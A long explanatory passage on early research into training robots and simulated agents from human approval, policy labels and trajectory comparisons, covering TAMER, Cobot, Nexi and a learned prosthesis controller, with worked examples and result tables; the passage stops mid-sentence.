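# Teaching Robots by Judging Them: Early Learning from Approval, Policy Labels and Trajectory Comparisons

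## What does it mean to teach a robot by judging it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores. Usually a programmer writes the function that computes the score. Teaching a machine by judging it means replacing that function with a person's judgments. A trainer watches a robot or a simulated agent and responds with "good" or "bad", "right" or "wrong", or "I preferred the other one", and a learning algorithm has to turn those responses into behaviour. Researchers worked on this with toy dogs, simulated arms and small video games, mostly between about 2000 and 2017, before anyone trained a large language model on human ratings.

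### A two-joint arm

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) simulated a powered prosthesis as an arm with two moving joints, an elbow and a wrist, that should reach a certain pose and hold it. Their settings can illustrate most of the vocabulary.

The *state* is the information the learning program has at a given moment. Here it consists of four numbers: the angle of each of the two joints, and two signals from electrodes over the user's muscles, one comparing biceps with triceps and the other comparing the muscles that flex the wrist with those that extend it. An *action* is what the program can do next, which here means setting a turning speed for each joint. It picks a new pair of speeds every five milliseconds. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action from the state. Pilarski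 and colleagues used a policy that draws each speed at random from a bell curve, so that the arm tries different movements. Learning adjusts the curve's centre and width.

The *environmental reward* is the number that a programmed function returns at each step. For the arm, it is +1 when both joints are within 0.1 radians (just under six degrees) of their target angles, and −0.5 otherwise. The reward specifies what the arm should achieve but not how it should move, as Sutton and Barto recommend in *Reinforcement Learning*.

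Rewards come step by step, so the program needs a way of adding them up. The *return* is that sum, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, the value Pilarski and colleagues chose, a reward half a second away (100 steps) counts for about 37% of an immediate one. If the arm reaches the pose after n steps and stays there indefinitely, the return is 150 × 0.99ⁿ − 50. This is about 73 if the arm arrives after 20 steps, 5 if it arrives after 100, and −50 if it never arrives. Maximising the return therefore favours reaching the pose quickly, even though the reward function has no term for speed. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count and this advantage would disappear, because an arm far from the pose gets −0.5 on the next step whichever way it turns.

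The delay also creates the problem of *credit assignment*. When the first +1 arrives, some of the hundred earlier decisions helped and others hindered, but the number does not show which did which.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition rules, a reward function and a discount factor. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) uses the notation MDP\R for an MDP without its reward function, which a trainer's judgements have to replace.

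### Why there may be no reward to write

The arm's reward function works because somebody already knew the target angles. Pilarski and colleagues give the case of an amputee who wants to "zip up my new backpack". She has a clear goal but no list of joint angles that would achieve it. Even clinic staff may struggle to express the goal as control parameters or match it to gestures the limb can already make. Most learning systems before theirs took the reward from expert knowledge or measured position errors, so the wearer could not change what the limb was learning.

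A swarm of small robots is harder still to teach. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, point out that a person can hardly impersonate one member of a swarm and usually does not know what that member should do. She knows what the swarm should achieve, but someone has to work out from that what each robot should do. Simulation helps little, because the computation it needs grows faster than the number of robots, and real robots differ from one another through manufacturing tolerances. Without a simulator, a reward function cannot use quantities such as the distance to a target, because the robots cannot measure it.

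Practice is also slow and risky for a robot. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, observe that a robot that can act ten times a second needs nearly 17 minutes to collect ten thousand samples, however fast its processor is. A robotic car also cannot have a thousand tries at a mountain road. So even where a programmer could write the reward, a person who already understands the task might save the robot many expensive mistakes.

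A person who teaches a robot by judging it leaves the robot in control and needs only to recognise good behaviour. To teach by demonstration, she would have to control the robot or perform the task herself to give it examples to copy.

That lower demand matters when a robot has more motors than a person can control through a simple interface, or when steering takes expert skill, as with a helicopter. Judging can also be easier than giving advice, because a trainer often knows that a movement went badly but can't say why. It is less certain that judging is less tiring. The MIT Media Lab project page *Robot Learning from Human-Generated Rewards* says only that it may take less expertise and mental effort than demonstrating, which is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement.

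### Three ways to judge the same arm

In the simplest form of approval, a trainer watches a robot arm move, with the target pose drawn over its current one. She can press one key to give +0.5 or another to give −0.5. If she presses neither, the program records 0.

Researchers have interpreted the trainer's press in two ways, which lead to different algorithms. Pilarski and colleagues treat it as an ordinary reward and leave the program to work out which actions bring the most reward over time. Knox and Stone, whose TAMER framework trains agents from approval alone, treat it as a complete judgment of what the arm has just done, since the trainer has already considered where the movement leads. Suppose the elbow must first swing away from the target to clear the edge of a table. Under Knox and Stone's interpretation, a trainer who understands this approves of the swing, and the program should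 simply repeat what she approves of. Under Pilarski and colleagues' interpretation, the program must still add up the rewards that follow the swing to determine whether the detour was worthwhile.

Under either interpretation, the program still has to infer a lot. If a trainer takes half a second to react, the program has made a hundred more decisions by then, so it has to work out which part of the movement she meant. It has to guess what she would think of poses she has never seen. It also needs a rule for interpreting silence, which might mean that she is indifferent, is content or has stopped watching.

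A policy label differs from a reward, even when the trainer presses the same key. Suppose each of the arm's two joints can only bend, extend or hold still, which gives nine possible actions. The elbow needs to bend further, but the program extends it while holding the wrist still, and the trainer says "wrong". *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats this as a statement that the action is not the best one in that state, and attaches no size to it. If "wrong" were a reward, someone would have to decide whether it meant −1 or −100, and the word gives no basis for choosing.

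After receiving the label, the program still has to find the best action among eight candidates. It must also decide how much weight to give the label. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the correct answer but that noise sometimes turns a "right" into a "wrong" before it reaches the machine, so a single label makes an action more or less likely to be correct, but not certain. They also assume that each label refers to the action just performed, and leave the problem of slow human reactions to later work. That is a small assumption in the board-like games they used, where the program can wait for an answer, but it would be a large one for an arm that makes 200 decisions a second.

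For a comparison, the trainer watches two recorded reaches from start to finish. In one, the arm gets to the pose quickly, overshoots and swings back. In the other, which she prefers, it approaches slowly and stops at the pose. Akrour and colleagues require only that she can tell a more suitable behaviour from a less suitable one. They treat her choice as evidence that the slow reach has the higher return by a standard she has in mind but has never written down.

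Here the trainer has said only that the slow reach was better, not that it was good, and she has not judged any particular moment. The program has to infer her standard. She may have disliked the overshoot, or she may distrust all fast movements. A single choice fits both explanations, and the two reaches, each two seconds long, contain 800 decisions in total. The program needs more comparisons to tell the explanations apart, and then it has to search for policies that score well by the inferred standard. Akrour and colleagues limited themselves to between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings, reasoning that a human expert would not put up with many more.

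### Robot dogs and a chat-room character

People also say "good" to mean "closer than last time", and the early experiments borrowed this meaning from animal trainers, who use *shaping* to mean rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour they want. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a program that edits a robot's innate action sequences in response to well-timed reinforcement. An RWI B21 mobile robot learned several distinct tasks using this program.

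Clicker training is a form of shaping that dog and dolphin trainers made popular. The trainer first sounds a clicker and gives the animal a treat, some 20 to 50 times, until the animal gets excited at the click alone. The click can then mark progress. To teach a dog to spin clockwise, the trainer first clicks at the slightest turn of the head to the right, and later only when the body starts to turn. The dog gets the treat when it completes the circle. *Robotic clicker training* (Kaplan, Oudeyer and Kubinyi, 2002) applied the method to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged pet robot.

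The patent *Training of autonomous robots* describes how clicker training was adapted for a robot. The inventors had first tried waiting for the robot to sit on its own and then saying "sit", but this took too long with many behaviours to name. In the clicker version, the word "good" replaces the click, and "Bravo" or a pat on the head replaces the treat. The robot already has many behaviours, and a graph records which can follow which and how likely each transition is. When the trainer says "good", the program explores behaviours near the current one. For example, a trainer who wants the robot to dig says "good" when it sits. She stays silent when it then pushes with both front legs, but says "good" again when it lifts its left front leg as if to wave hello, because that is closer to digging. When it digs, she says "Bravo" and adds the command word.

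The robot now has a small credit-assignment problem, since the command might refer to digging or to the whole routine of sitting, waving and digging. It performs the full sequence on command and, if no praise follows, tries shorter versions until the trainer is satisfied. The method's weakness is its reliance on the designer's graph of which behaviours are close to one another. If the trainer has a different idea of closeness, saying "good" leads the robot to a behaviour she did not intend, and the inventors admit that people disagree about which behaviours are close. In the same year Blumberg and colleagues applied clicker training to a simulated dog, which learned sequences of several actions and tied them to spoken cues. Knox and Stone note that neither group tested its dog against an explicit measure of performance, so the two projects show that the technique can be implemented but provide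 little evidence of how well it teaches.

Cobot came a little earlier and is better documented. It was a program that appeared as a character in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world where people had been chatting since 1990. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (*Cobot*, 2001) wanted it to start conversations as well as answer, and thought that hand-written rules about when to speak would be inaccurate and soon out of date. Every few minutes the program chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, remarking on the mood of the room, starting a word game called a roll call or staying silent. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Hugging it also counted as a reward and spanking it as a punishment, but both carried less weight than the commands.

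Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, about one for every twenty actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of them gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one enthusiast, User M, gave it 594 times. The designers had expected such a user and had Cobot learn separately for each person, then blend the results according to who was in the room. It learned hardly any preference among the nine actions for most people, but for User M it learned to choose roll calls with probability 0.99, and its behaviour shifted sharply toward them whenever M entered the room.

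Meanwhile, the average reward per step fell. Isbell and colleagues attribute this to users getting bored with things that had amused them at first, and to satisfied users, including M, no longer bothering to say so. This is a problem for treating approval as a reward to maximise, because the usual measure of success fell while the program got better at pleasing its most devoted trainers.

Cobot had no body, and much of the founding work on robots also used no physical robot. The prosthetic arm was simulated. Griffith and colleagues tested policy labels on a five-by-five Pac-Man board and an even smaller version of Frogger, with a program in place of a human trainer. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) counted only two earlier projects on learning from human reward that had used a robot, though they seem to have left out the clicker-trained dogs. In one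 project, the robot learned partly in simulation, with help from a programmed reward and demonstrations. In the other, the trainer was one of the study's authors, who pressed the buttons according to a fixed procedure. When Knox and colleagues taught a physical robot by approval alone, nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer misread what the robot was doing or sensing, a problem that is mostly absent in simulations.

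## How can a machine learn from approval alone?

Knox and colleagues trained that robot with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER program learns to predict how much the trainer would approve of each available action, then takes the one with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone introduced the framework in *TAMER* (2008), where they tested it on Tetris. A year later they extended it to tasks that move too fast for a trainer to judge each action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts TAMER among the first methods that resemble the modern technique of the same name, which developers use to train language models.

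### Predicting the trainer's response

Knox and Stone suppose the trainer has a function H(s, a) in her head, which gives the number she would assign to action a in state s. The program has no access to H, so it builds an estimate, written Ĥ(s, a), from her key presses. Every action she judges becomes a training example, with the state and the action as input and her signal as the label. Fitting a function to labelled examples is called supervised learning, and it is usually much easier than reinforcement learning.

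In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time into a grid 10 squares wide and 20 high. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. As in most Tetris research, an action here is the final resting place of a piece, so the program does not have to steer the piece as it falls. On each turn the program goes through four steps.

1. It reads what the trainer has pressed since the last turn. One key means approval and the other disapproval, and repeated presses make the signal stronger.
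2. If she pressed something, it compares her signal with the one it had predicted and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. If she pressed nothing, it leaves the model as it is.
4. It works out how the board would look after each legal placement of the new piece, predicts her approval of each, and picks the highest.

The model is a weighted sum. Knox and Stone described the board with 22 numbers, or features, including the height of each column, the height differences between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them). The model's inputs are the changes that a placement makes to these features. Suppose that all the weights are zero and that a piece creates two holes and raises the tallest column by one. The model predicts 0, and the trainer presses the disapproval key once, for −1, so the error is −1. Each weight then changes by the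 step size times the error times the change in its feature. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on holes becomes −0.02 and the weight on the tallest column −0.01. If we ignore the other features, a placement that makes the same changes now has a predicted approval of −0.05, so the program prefers one that creates no holes and does not raise the tallest column, which still has a predicted approval of 0.

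The prediction of −0.05 is a poor estimate of −1, but the program only uses predictions to rank actions. If Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order as H, both lead to the same choices. The single key press also affects boards the trainer has never seen, because the weight on holes applies wherever a hole appears. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network.

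The model has to score actions, or the changes they cause, and not just states. When Knox and colleagues tried to model approval as a function of the state alone, the program learned nothing appreciable. A trainer who scores actions only has to give the best action the highest score in each state, while a trainer who scores states has to put an enormous number of them in the right order.

Reinforcement learning programs usually need to try actions that seem worse now and then, in case one turns out to be better. Knox and Stone found that TAMER programs could mostly do without this. Repeated disapproval lowers the approval the program predicts for an action until another action has a higher prediction, and the program then tries that one. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action or can't judge its value.

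In step 3 of the loop, the program skips the update when the trainer is silent. If it counted silence as a 0, every unjudged move would pull its prediction back towards zero, and a satisfied trainer who stopped pressing keys would slowly erase what she had taught. But skipping the update also means that the program learns nothing from silence, even when the trainer means something by it.

The trainer may also change her mind about what deserves approval. Knox and colleagues expected trainers of machines to raise their standards over time, the way clicker trainers do with dogs, but had not tested this. They therefore recommended learning algorithms that adjust after every signal and give more weight to recent ones. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses the same concern by comparing only scores that a trainer gave within a short time of each other.

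### Why the program does not look ahead

An ordinary reinforcement learning program maximises the return, but a TAMER program maximises only the next signal, so its discount factor γ, in the notation used for the prosthetic arm, is 0. Knox and Stone (2009) described how to convert Sarsa, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action, into TAMER. The programmer sets γ to 0, replaces the reward with the trainer's signal, skips the update when that signal is 0, and makes the program always choose the action with the highest prediction. She also removes the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier steps. With a normal reward function, a program changed in these ways would fail at most tasks.

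A machine can learn from approval alone because the trainer has already looked ahead. In checkers, a typical reward function returns 0 until the end of the game, so the program has to work out which of its many moves lost it. Knox and colleagues point out that a trainer who knows the game can disapprove of a bad move at once, before the program loses a piece. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) compares the trainer's signal to a noisy and slightly delayed sample of the expected return, given how she expects the program to play from then on. A program that summed these signals would count the same future rewards several times.

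In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a simulated car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but it must first rock back and forth to gather momentum. The environmental reward is −1 for every step until it arrives, so every action looks equally bad until the first success. A trainer who understands the problem will approve when the car backs up the left-hand slope, just as she would approve of the elbow's detour around the table.

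TAMER therefore depends on the trainer judging in this way. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) concludes that TAMER learns a bad policy from a trainer who rewards only immediate results. In Mountain Car, for example, a trainer who pressed the approval key only when the car reached the flag would teach TAMER almost nothing about how to get there.

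It also puts more work on the trainer. She has to know which way the robot should turn at each corner, although it might be easier to let it find the route and approve when it arrives. According to Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), algorithms that optimize for long-term reward demand less of the trainer when they work, but are harder to design. They also report that TAMER did better on many complex tasks than the best of these algorithms at the time. Knox and Stone (2015) later studied how heavily a program should discount future approval.

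*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as a method that replaces the task's reward. This classification describes what the program maximises. But Knox and Stone warn that H is not an exact substitute for a reward function, because H already determines the policy, whereas the program would have to work out the policy from a reward function.

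### Which moment did she mean?

In Tetris, the trainer judges one placement at a time while the next piece is falling, so the program can match her judgment to the right action. The only drawback is that the program must choose the next placement before it receives her judgment of the last one, so it may repeat a mistake once.

The simulated car acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can respond. Knox and Stone deal with this by describing the trainer's reaction time as a probability density f. The credit for a past time step is the probability that she was reacting to that step. For a step that began t₂ seconds before her key press and ended t₁ seconds before it:

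credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₁ to x = t₂

The credits of all the steps add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay was possible. The window is 0.4 seconds long, so the credit for a step is the part of it that falls inside the window, divided by 0.4. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, the last four steps share the credit like this:

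| Step before the key press | Seconds before the press | Seconds inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The program multiplies the features of each step by its credit, adds up the results, and updates the model as if the trainer had judged this weighted sum. If she disapproves just after the car changes direction, most of the blame goes to what it was doing before the change, and none to the step she has not had time to see. The calculation assumes that each key press refers to a single step. Knox and Stone accept that this will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm from it because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps.

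The idea for the delay curve came from a 1984 psychology experiment by William Hockley, in which people searched a display and pressed a button to report what they found. Their response times formed a hump with a long tail. Knox and colleagues proposed a curve of that shape (a gamma distribution), though the Mountain Car experiment later used a flat one. They also suggested giving each trainer a short search task first, to adapt the curve to her reactions. Later researchers have not agreed on a window, as *GUIDE* (2024) notes. *GUIDE* avoids the calculation by having trainers hover a mouse over a scale, which gives the program a score at every time step, and assumes the same constant delay for everyone.

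### Nine people teach Tetris

Knox and Stone recruited nine trainers for Tetris, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. They explained the two keys to the trainers, but not the features or the learning method. Their advice on strategy included disapproving of anything connected with a bad habit and rewarding a rare good move heavily. The trainers practised first, and the recorded run lasted ten games, or roughly 15 minutes.

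By the third game the programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned Tetris without a trainer.

| Learning method | Lines per game at game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | No learning until game 100 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
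| Genetic algorithm | No learning until game 500 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | No learning until game 100 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods search directly for good policies by playing many games with different sets of weights and keeping the sets that score well. The better of them eventually cleared nearly nine thousand times as many lines as TAMER, after playing a thousand times as many games. So approval brought the program to a decent level very quickly, but then the program stopped improving. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for a robot that wears out or breaks things while it learns, but policy search is the better choice in a simulated game, where extra attempts are easy to run.

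The figure of three games covers the program's training but not the trainers' practice. They had practised on two other programs before Knox and Stone recorded the third, so we can't infer from the figure how quickly a complete beginner could produce the same result.

The trainers contributed to the plateau. Their feedback increased until the third game and then fell sharply, and most trainers had stopped giving it by the end of the fifth because they did not think they could make the program play any better. Knox and Stone suspect the learning algorithm was the real limit. It makes small corrections of a fixed size, and others who used such corrections in Tetris also got poor results. It is also possible that a weighted sum of these features can represent a policy that clears hundreds of thousands of lines but cannot represent a trainer's approval accurately enough. The experiment can't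 separate these explanations, so it does not show how far human judgment itself could take a Tetris program.

A larger experiment suggests that the original results were not due to chance. Knox and colleagues had 79 undergraduates train Tetris programs that used 46 features. After 720 placements, 47 of the programs were clearing more than 100 lines per game, 23 were clearing one or none, and few were in between. However, 60 of the students trained programs that were designed to sometimes choose lower-rated moves, to test how trainers respond to misbehaviour. Of the 17 students who trained a normal TAMER program and stayed in the analysis, 16 got it to clear more than ten lines consistently, so most of the failures must have come from the groups with misbehaving programs.

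### Nineteen people teach a car

Mountain Car provided a closer comparison because Knox and Stone ran the rival programs themselves. Nineteen people each trained three cars for 20 episodes, or trips to the goal. The first car was for practice, and the results come from the other two. Knox and Stone told the trainers with a computing background to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest route, which prepared them well to judge its driving.

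Knox and Stone compared TAMER with two versions of Sarsa that learned from the environmental reward and used the same kind of model as TAMER. They tuned one to collect as much reward as possible over three episodes, and the other over 20. They changed one setting at a time and kept whatever worked best, for fifty rounds or more. This favored Sarsa, since the results leave out the driving done during tuning.

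On average, the human-trained cars beat the three-episode version throughout. They also beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. Over all 20 episodes, the human-trained cars spent less total time reaching the goal than either version. This advantage was much smaller than in Tetris and came from the early episodes.

Results also depended on the trainer. Cars taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while cars taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. Knox and Stone chose these groups by their results over all three runs, including the runs in the comparison, so some of the gap may be luck. Technical knowledge does not seem to explain the gap. The four trainers with no computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, although four people are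 too few to be sure.

Knox and Stone concluded that well-tuned programs that learn on their own are better at reaching the highest final performance. They proposed using approval early in training and environmental reward, where available, for fine-tuning.

These experiments had few trainers, and many were computer scientists. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, took TAMER to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 209 adults and 352 children trained a program to play Infinite Mario, a research version of the Mario video game. The program learned from both age groups, which is better evidence than the original papers gave that the method suits ordinary people. Visitors who could see how their program ranked against those of family and friends in the same room gave more feedback than visitors who could not. Their programs also scored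 higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

The museum study also explored a way to compensate for the drop in feedback after the first few minutes. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, used the visitors' recorded faces to train a model that predicts which key a person is pressing. In a simulation, a program could learn from these predictions alone. Nobody in the museum trained Mario this way, because reading faces reliably in real time was too difficult.

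### A robot called Nexi

Nexi is a humanoid robot on wheels. Knox and colleagues gave it four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward and stay still. Its state was the distance and angle to an object that the trainer could carry around the room, which a motion-capture system supplied. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. A third button switched learning on and off, and a fourth stopped the robot before it could hit something.

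To predict approval of a left turn, Nexi's program averaged the signals given for earlier left turns with the object in a similar position, instead of using a weighted sum. The number of turns it averaged was the square root of the number on record, rounded down, so with 30 left turns it used the closest five. It also shrank each signal towards zero according to how different the earlier situation was. Without this, one early "bad" could have stopped the robot from ever turning left again.

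Knox taught the robot five behaviours, changing only his feedback and the way he moved the object.

| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Minutes of active training | Minutes for the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, drive up to it and stop | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
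| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if the object repels it from behind, otherwise stay still | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Each action lasted 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, so Nexi learned the toy tantrum from fewer than 200 actions. That is very little practice for a physical robot, but the problem was also small, with only two state features and four actions.

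Some of the training sessions failed. *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER* lists the sessions in order. "Go to" succeeded first, magnetic control failed three times, and then the remaining four behaviours succeeded one after another. The most common cause of failure was that the object had moved out of range of the cameras. The program kept using the object's last known position, while Knox judged the robot by the object's actual position, so the program applied his signals to the wrong situations. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost track of the object.

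The other problem was that Nexi took a moment to change its movement after the program had chosen a new action. The program treated every trainer delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds as equally likely. Suppose the program switches from driving forward to turning left, but the wheels take half a second to respond. If the trainer disapproves of the forward movement he still sees, and his signal arrives 0.6 seconds after the switch, the program assigns two thirds of the disapproval to the left turn, which had not visibly begun when he made his judgment. Knox and colleagues responded by making each action long enough for a trainer to see and judge.

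The four later behaviours took far less time to teach than "go to". By then Knox had the alarm, a better teaching strategy and another half day of experience, and there is no way to tell which of these mattered most. He was also the only trainer, and he had invented the method. The experiment had no programmed score and no competing algorithm. It shows that one program can learn several different behaviours on a real robot from approval alone, but it doesn't show how well other people would manage or whether another method would have been faster.

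Mistakes also waste more time on a real robot. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) report that, in an earlier prototype, Nexi took a long time to get back to where it had been after a bad action. They had the robot say its next action aloud while still carrying out the current one, and gave the trainer two more buttons for judging the announcement. A person could then disapprove of "left" before the robot turned. People already tend to judge actions in advance, as when they shout at a dog that is eyeing a steak, though the Mountain Car instructions had asked trainers not to. Knox and colleagues built the system but had not yet compared training with and without the announcements.

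## Can approval be used as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning?

Pilarski and colleagues used a trainer's key presses as the reward for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike a TAMER program, theirs adds up all predicted future approval, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The algorithm needs almost no changes, so the same program can learn from a formula or from the person wearing the prosthetic limb. Pilarski and colleagues knew of no earlier muscle-driven prosthesis controller that could learn new movements from a single number supplied by its user.

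### The actor and the critic

The algorithm is an actor-critic method. It learns a policy, called the *actor*, and at the same time learns a *critic*, V(s), which estimates the return that will follow from state s under the current policy. It keeps no record of past movements, so its memory use stays constant and each update is quick, which suits a small computer inside a limb.

For each joint, the actor computes the mean speed μ and the spread σ of its bell curve from the state, then draws a speed a. The arm moves, the program receives a reward r and reads the new state s′, and the critic computes its prediction error:

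δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's estimate before the move, and r + γV(s′) is a revised estimate that includes one real reward. If δ is positive, the move turned out better than expected.

The program uses δ to make three corrections:

- It changes V(s) in proportion to δ.
- It changes the mean speed in proportion to δ(a − μ). If the arm turned faster than the mean and the result was better than expected, the mean goes up.
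- It changes the logarithm of the spread in proportion to δ[(a − μ)²/σ² − 1]. The bracket is negative when the speed was within one σ of the mean and positive when it was further away. Good results near the mean therefore narrow the spread, and good results from unusual speeds widen it.

Speeds for the simulated motors run from −1023 to 1023. Suppose μ is 100, σ is 200 and the actor draws a speed of 200. The critic predicts 0.2 both before and after the move, and the trainer presses the approval key, which gives a reward of +0.5. Then δ = 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.498. With the step sizes that Pilarski and colleagues chose, and ignoring earlier moves, V(s) rises to about 0.25, μ rises to about 100.5 and σ falls to about 199.3. One key press hardly changes how the arm behaves. Most learning steps involve no key press, and δ then comes only from the difference between two predictions.

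The decision that earned a reward may have come a few steps earlier. To credit earlier decisions too, the program keeps an *eligibility trace* for each weight, which records how much that weight contributed to recent decisions. At every step it multiplies the trace by λ and adds the latest contribution. Pilarski and colleagues set λ to 0.3, so a decision keeps 30% of its credit after one step, 9% after two and less than 1% after four steps, which take only 20 milliseconds.

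Learning across longer delays depends on the critic. If the arm often passes through a certain state before the trainer approves, V rises for that state. A move that leads into it then produces a positive δ before the trainer presses a key. In principle, the program could therefore learn to swing the elbow around the edge of a table even if the trainer approved only of the finished reach.

The spread σ starts at 1023, equal to the top speed, so the arm's first movements are close to random. As the critic's predictions improve, δ shrinks, and Pilarski and colleagues found that σ fell too. By the end of one human-trained run, σ was below 1 for the relaxed pose, below 200 for reaching and below 400 for the retracted pose. The mean speeds had settled into short bursts that moved the arm from one pose to the next, with stillness in between.

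Pilarski and colleagues expect σ to rise again if the wearer stops rewarding a movement, so that the arm starts to experiment when her wishes change. Their update rule only partly supports this. If every speed falls equally short of the expected reward, σ stays about the same on average, because the few draws far from the mean each change it more than the many draws close to the mean, and the two effects cancel. It would grow only if unusual speeds earned more reward than the usual ones. This happens when a trainer starts to approve of a different movement, but not when she only stops giving approval.

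### Four muscles and 4.6 million features

Pilarski and colleagues placed the electrodes over four muscle groups on the left arm of one able-bodied person. Every ten seconds they signalled the person to reach, relax or retract the arm. They made two recordings of about five minutes each, on different days, and kept one for testing.

During training, the program replayed the other recording over and over while the simulated arm responded to it. The program chose new speeds and updated its weights after every 5 milliseconds of recorded data. Because the muscle signals were recorded, they could not change in response to the arm's mistakes the way a wearer's signals would.

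A weighted sum of the state's four numbers can't represent a policy with separate bursts and pauses, so Pilarski and colleagues used *tile coding*, which lays several grids over the four-dimensional space of states and represents each state by the cell it falls into on each grid. A grid with 5 divisions along each dimension has 5⁴ = 625 cells, so what the program learns in one cell applies to a wide range of similar states. A grid with 20 divisions along each dimension has 160,000 cells and can separate states that are nearly alike.

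They used grids with 5, 8, 12 and 20 divisions and laid 25 slightly shifted copies of each, which makes 4,636,425 cells. One extra feature that is always on brings the total to 4,636,426 binary features. The state falls into exactly one cell of each of the 100 grids, so only 101 features are active at a time, and the program adds up just their 101 weights.

These features do not depend on which electrode sits over which muscle. Pilarski and colleagues see this as useful for amputees whose surgeons have attached severed nerves to other muscles, since their signals come from unusual places.

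The program first learned to control the wrist and the elbow separately, for 100,000 steps each, while the simulation moved the other joint through the correct motion. Then it controlled both. Training in stages sped up learning and made the trainer's job easier, because her early key presses concerned only one joint. But moving a joint correctly and showing a target pose on the trainer's screen both require someone to know the correct motion already. An amputee who wants to zip up a backpack has no such target to display, so the trainer in the experiment had more help than an amputee would have.

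### A programmed reward and a person's

The table compares the two training runs.

| | Programmed reward | Human reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at each step | +1 with both joints within 0.1 radians of the target, otherwise −0.5 | +0.5 or −0.5 for a key press, 0 for silence |
| Learning steps | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Length of the replayed muscle data | 62.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Time asked of the trainer | None | Under 10 minutes |
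| Result on the other day's recording | Tracked the targets for most of the test | Tracked the targets for most of the test |

Pilarski and colleagues do not explain how ten minutes of a trainer's time covered 25 minutes of muscle data. The simulation may have run faster than the recording, or the trainer may have been needed for only part of the data.

Pilarski and colleagues fixed the length of each run in advance and did not report how well the programmed reward had done after 300,000 steps, so the table does not show that a person teaches the arm two and a half times as fast as a formula. They published graphs of the joint angles but no error figures. On those graphs, the human-trained arm holds some poses slightly off target. They attribute most of this to the trainer, who judged by eye when a pose was good enough. This could be an advantage for a wearer, since her own opinion of the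 pose is what counts. More training made the reaching and retracted poses steadier.

The evidence is also limited because the arm was simulated, all the muscle signals came from one person, and Pilarski and colleagues did not measure how results varied between trainers. Based on early trials with the physical arm, they expected the method to transfer to it. They showed that an unmodified actor-critic algorithm can learn a two-joint task from one person's approval, given some help with the timing of her signals.

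### Stretching a key press

That help was necessary because a key press rewards only a single 5-millisecond step, and the hundreds of steps around it get zero reward. When Pilarski and colleagues delivered the reward this way, δ stayed high, and μ and σ never settled. The critic cannot predict which of several hundred nearly identical steps will bring a reward.

Silence makes this worse, because the arm's program, unlike TAMER, counts it as a reward of 0. With the published settings, if the arm held one pose and the trainer pressed nothing, the critic's estimate for that pose would halve about every 2.4 seconds. Her next "good" would then again be a higher reward than the critic predicted.

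Pilarski and colleagues therefore let each press fade out over the following steps. The rule they printed is:

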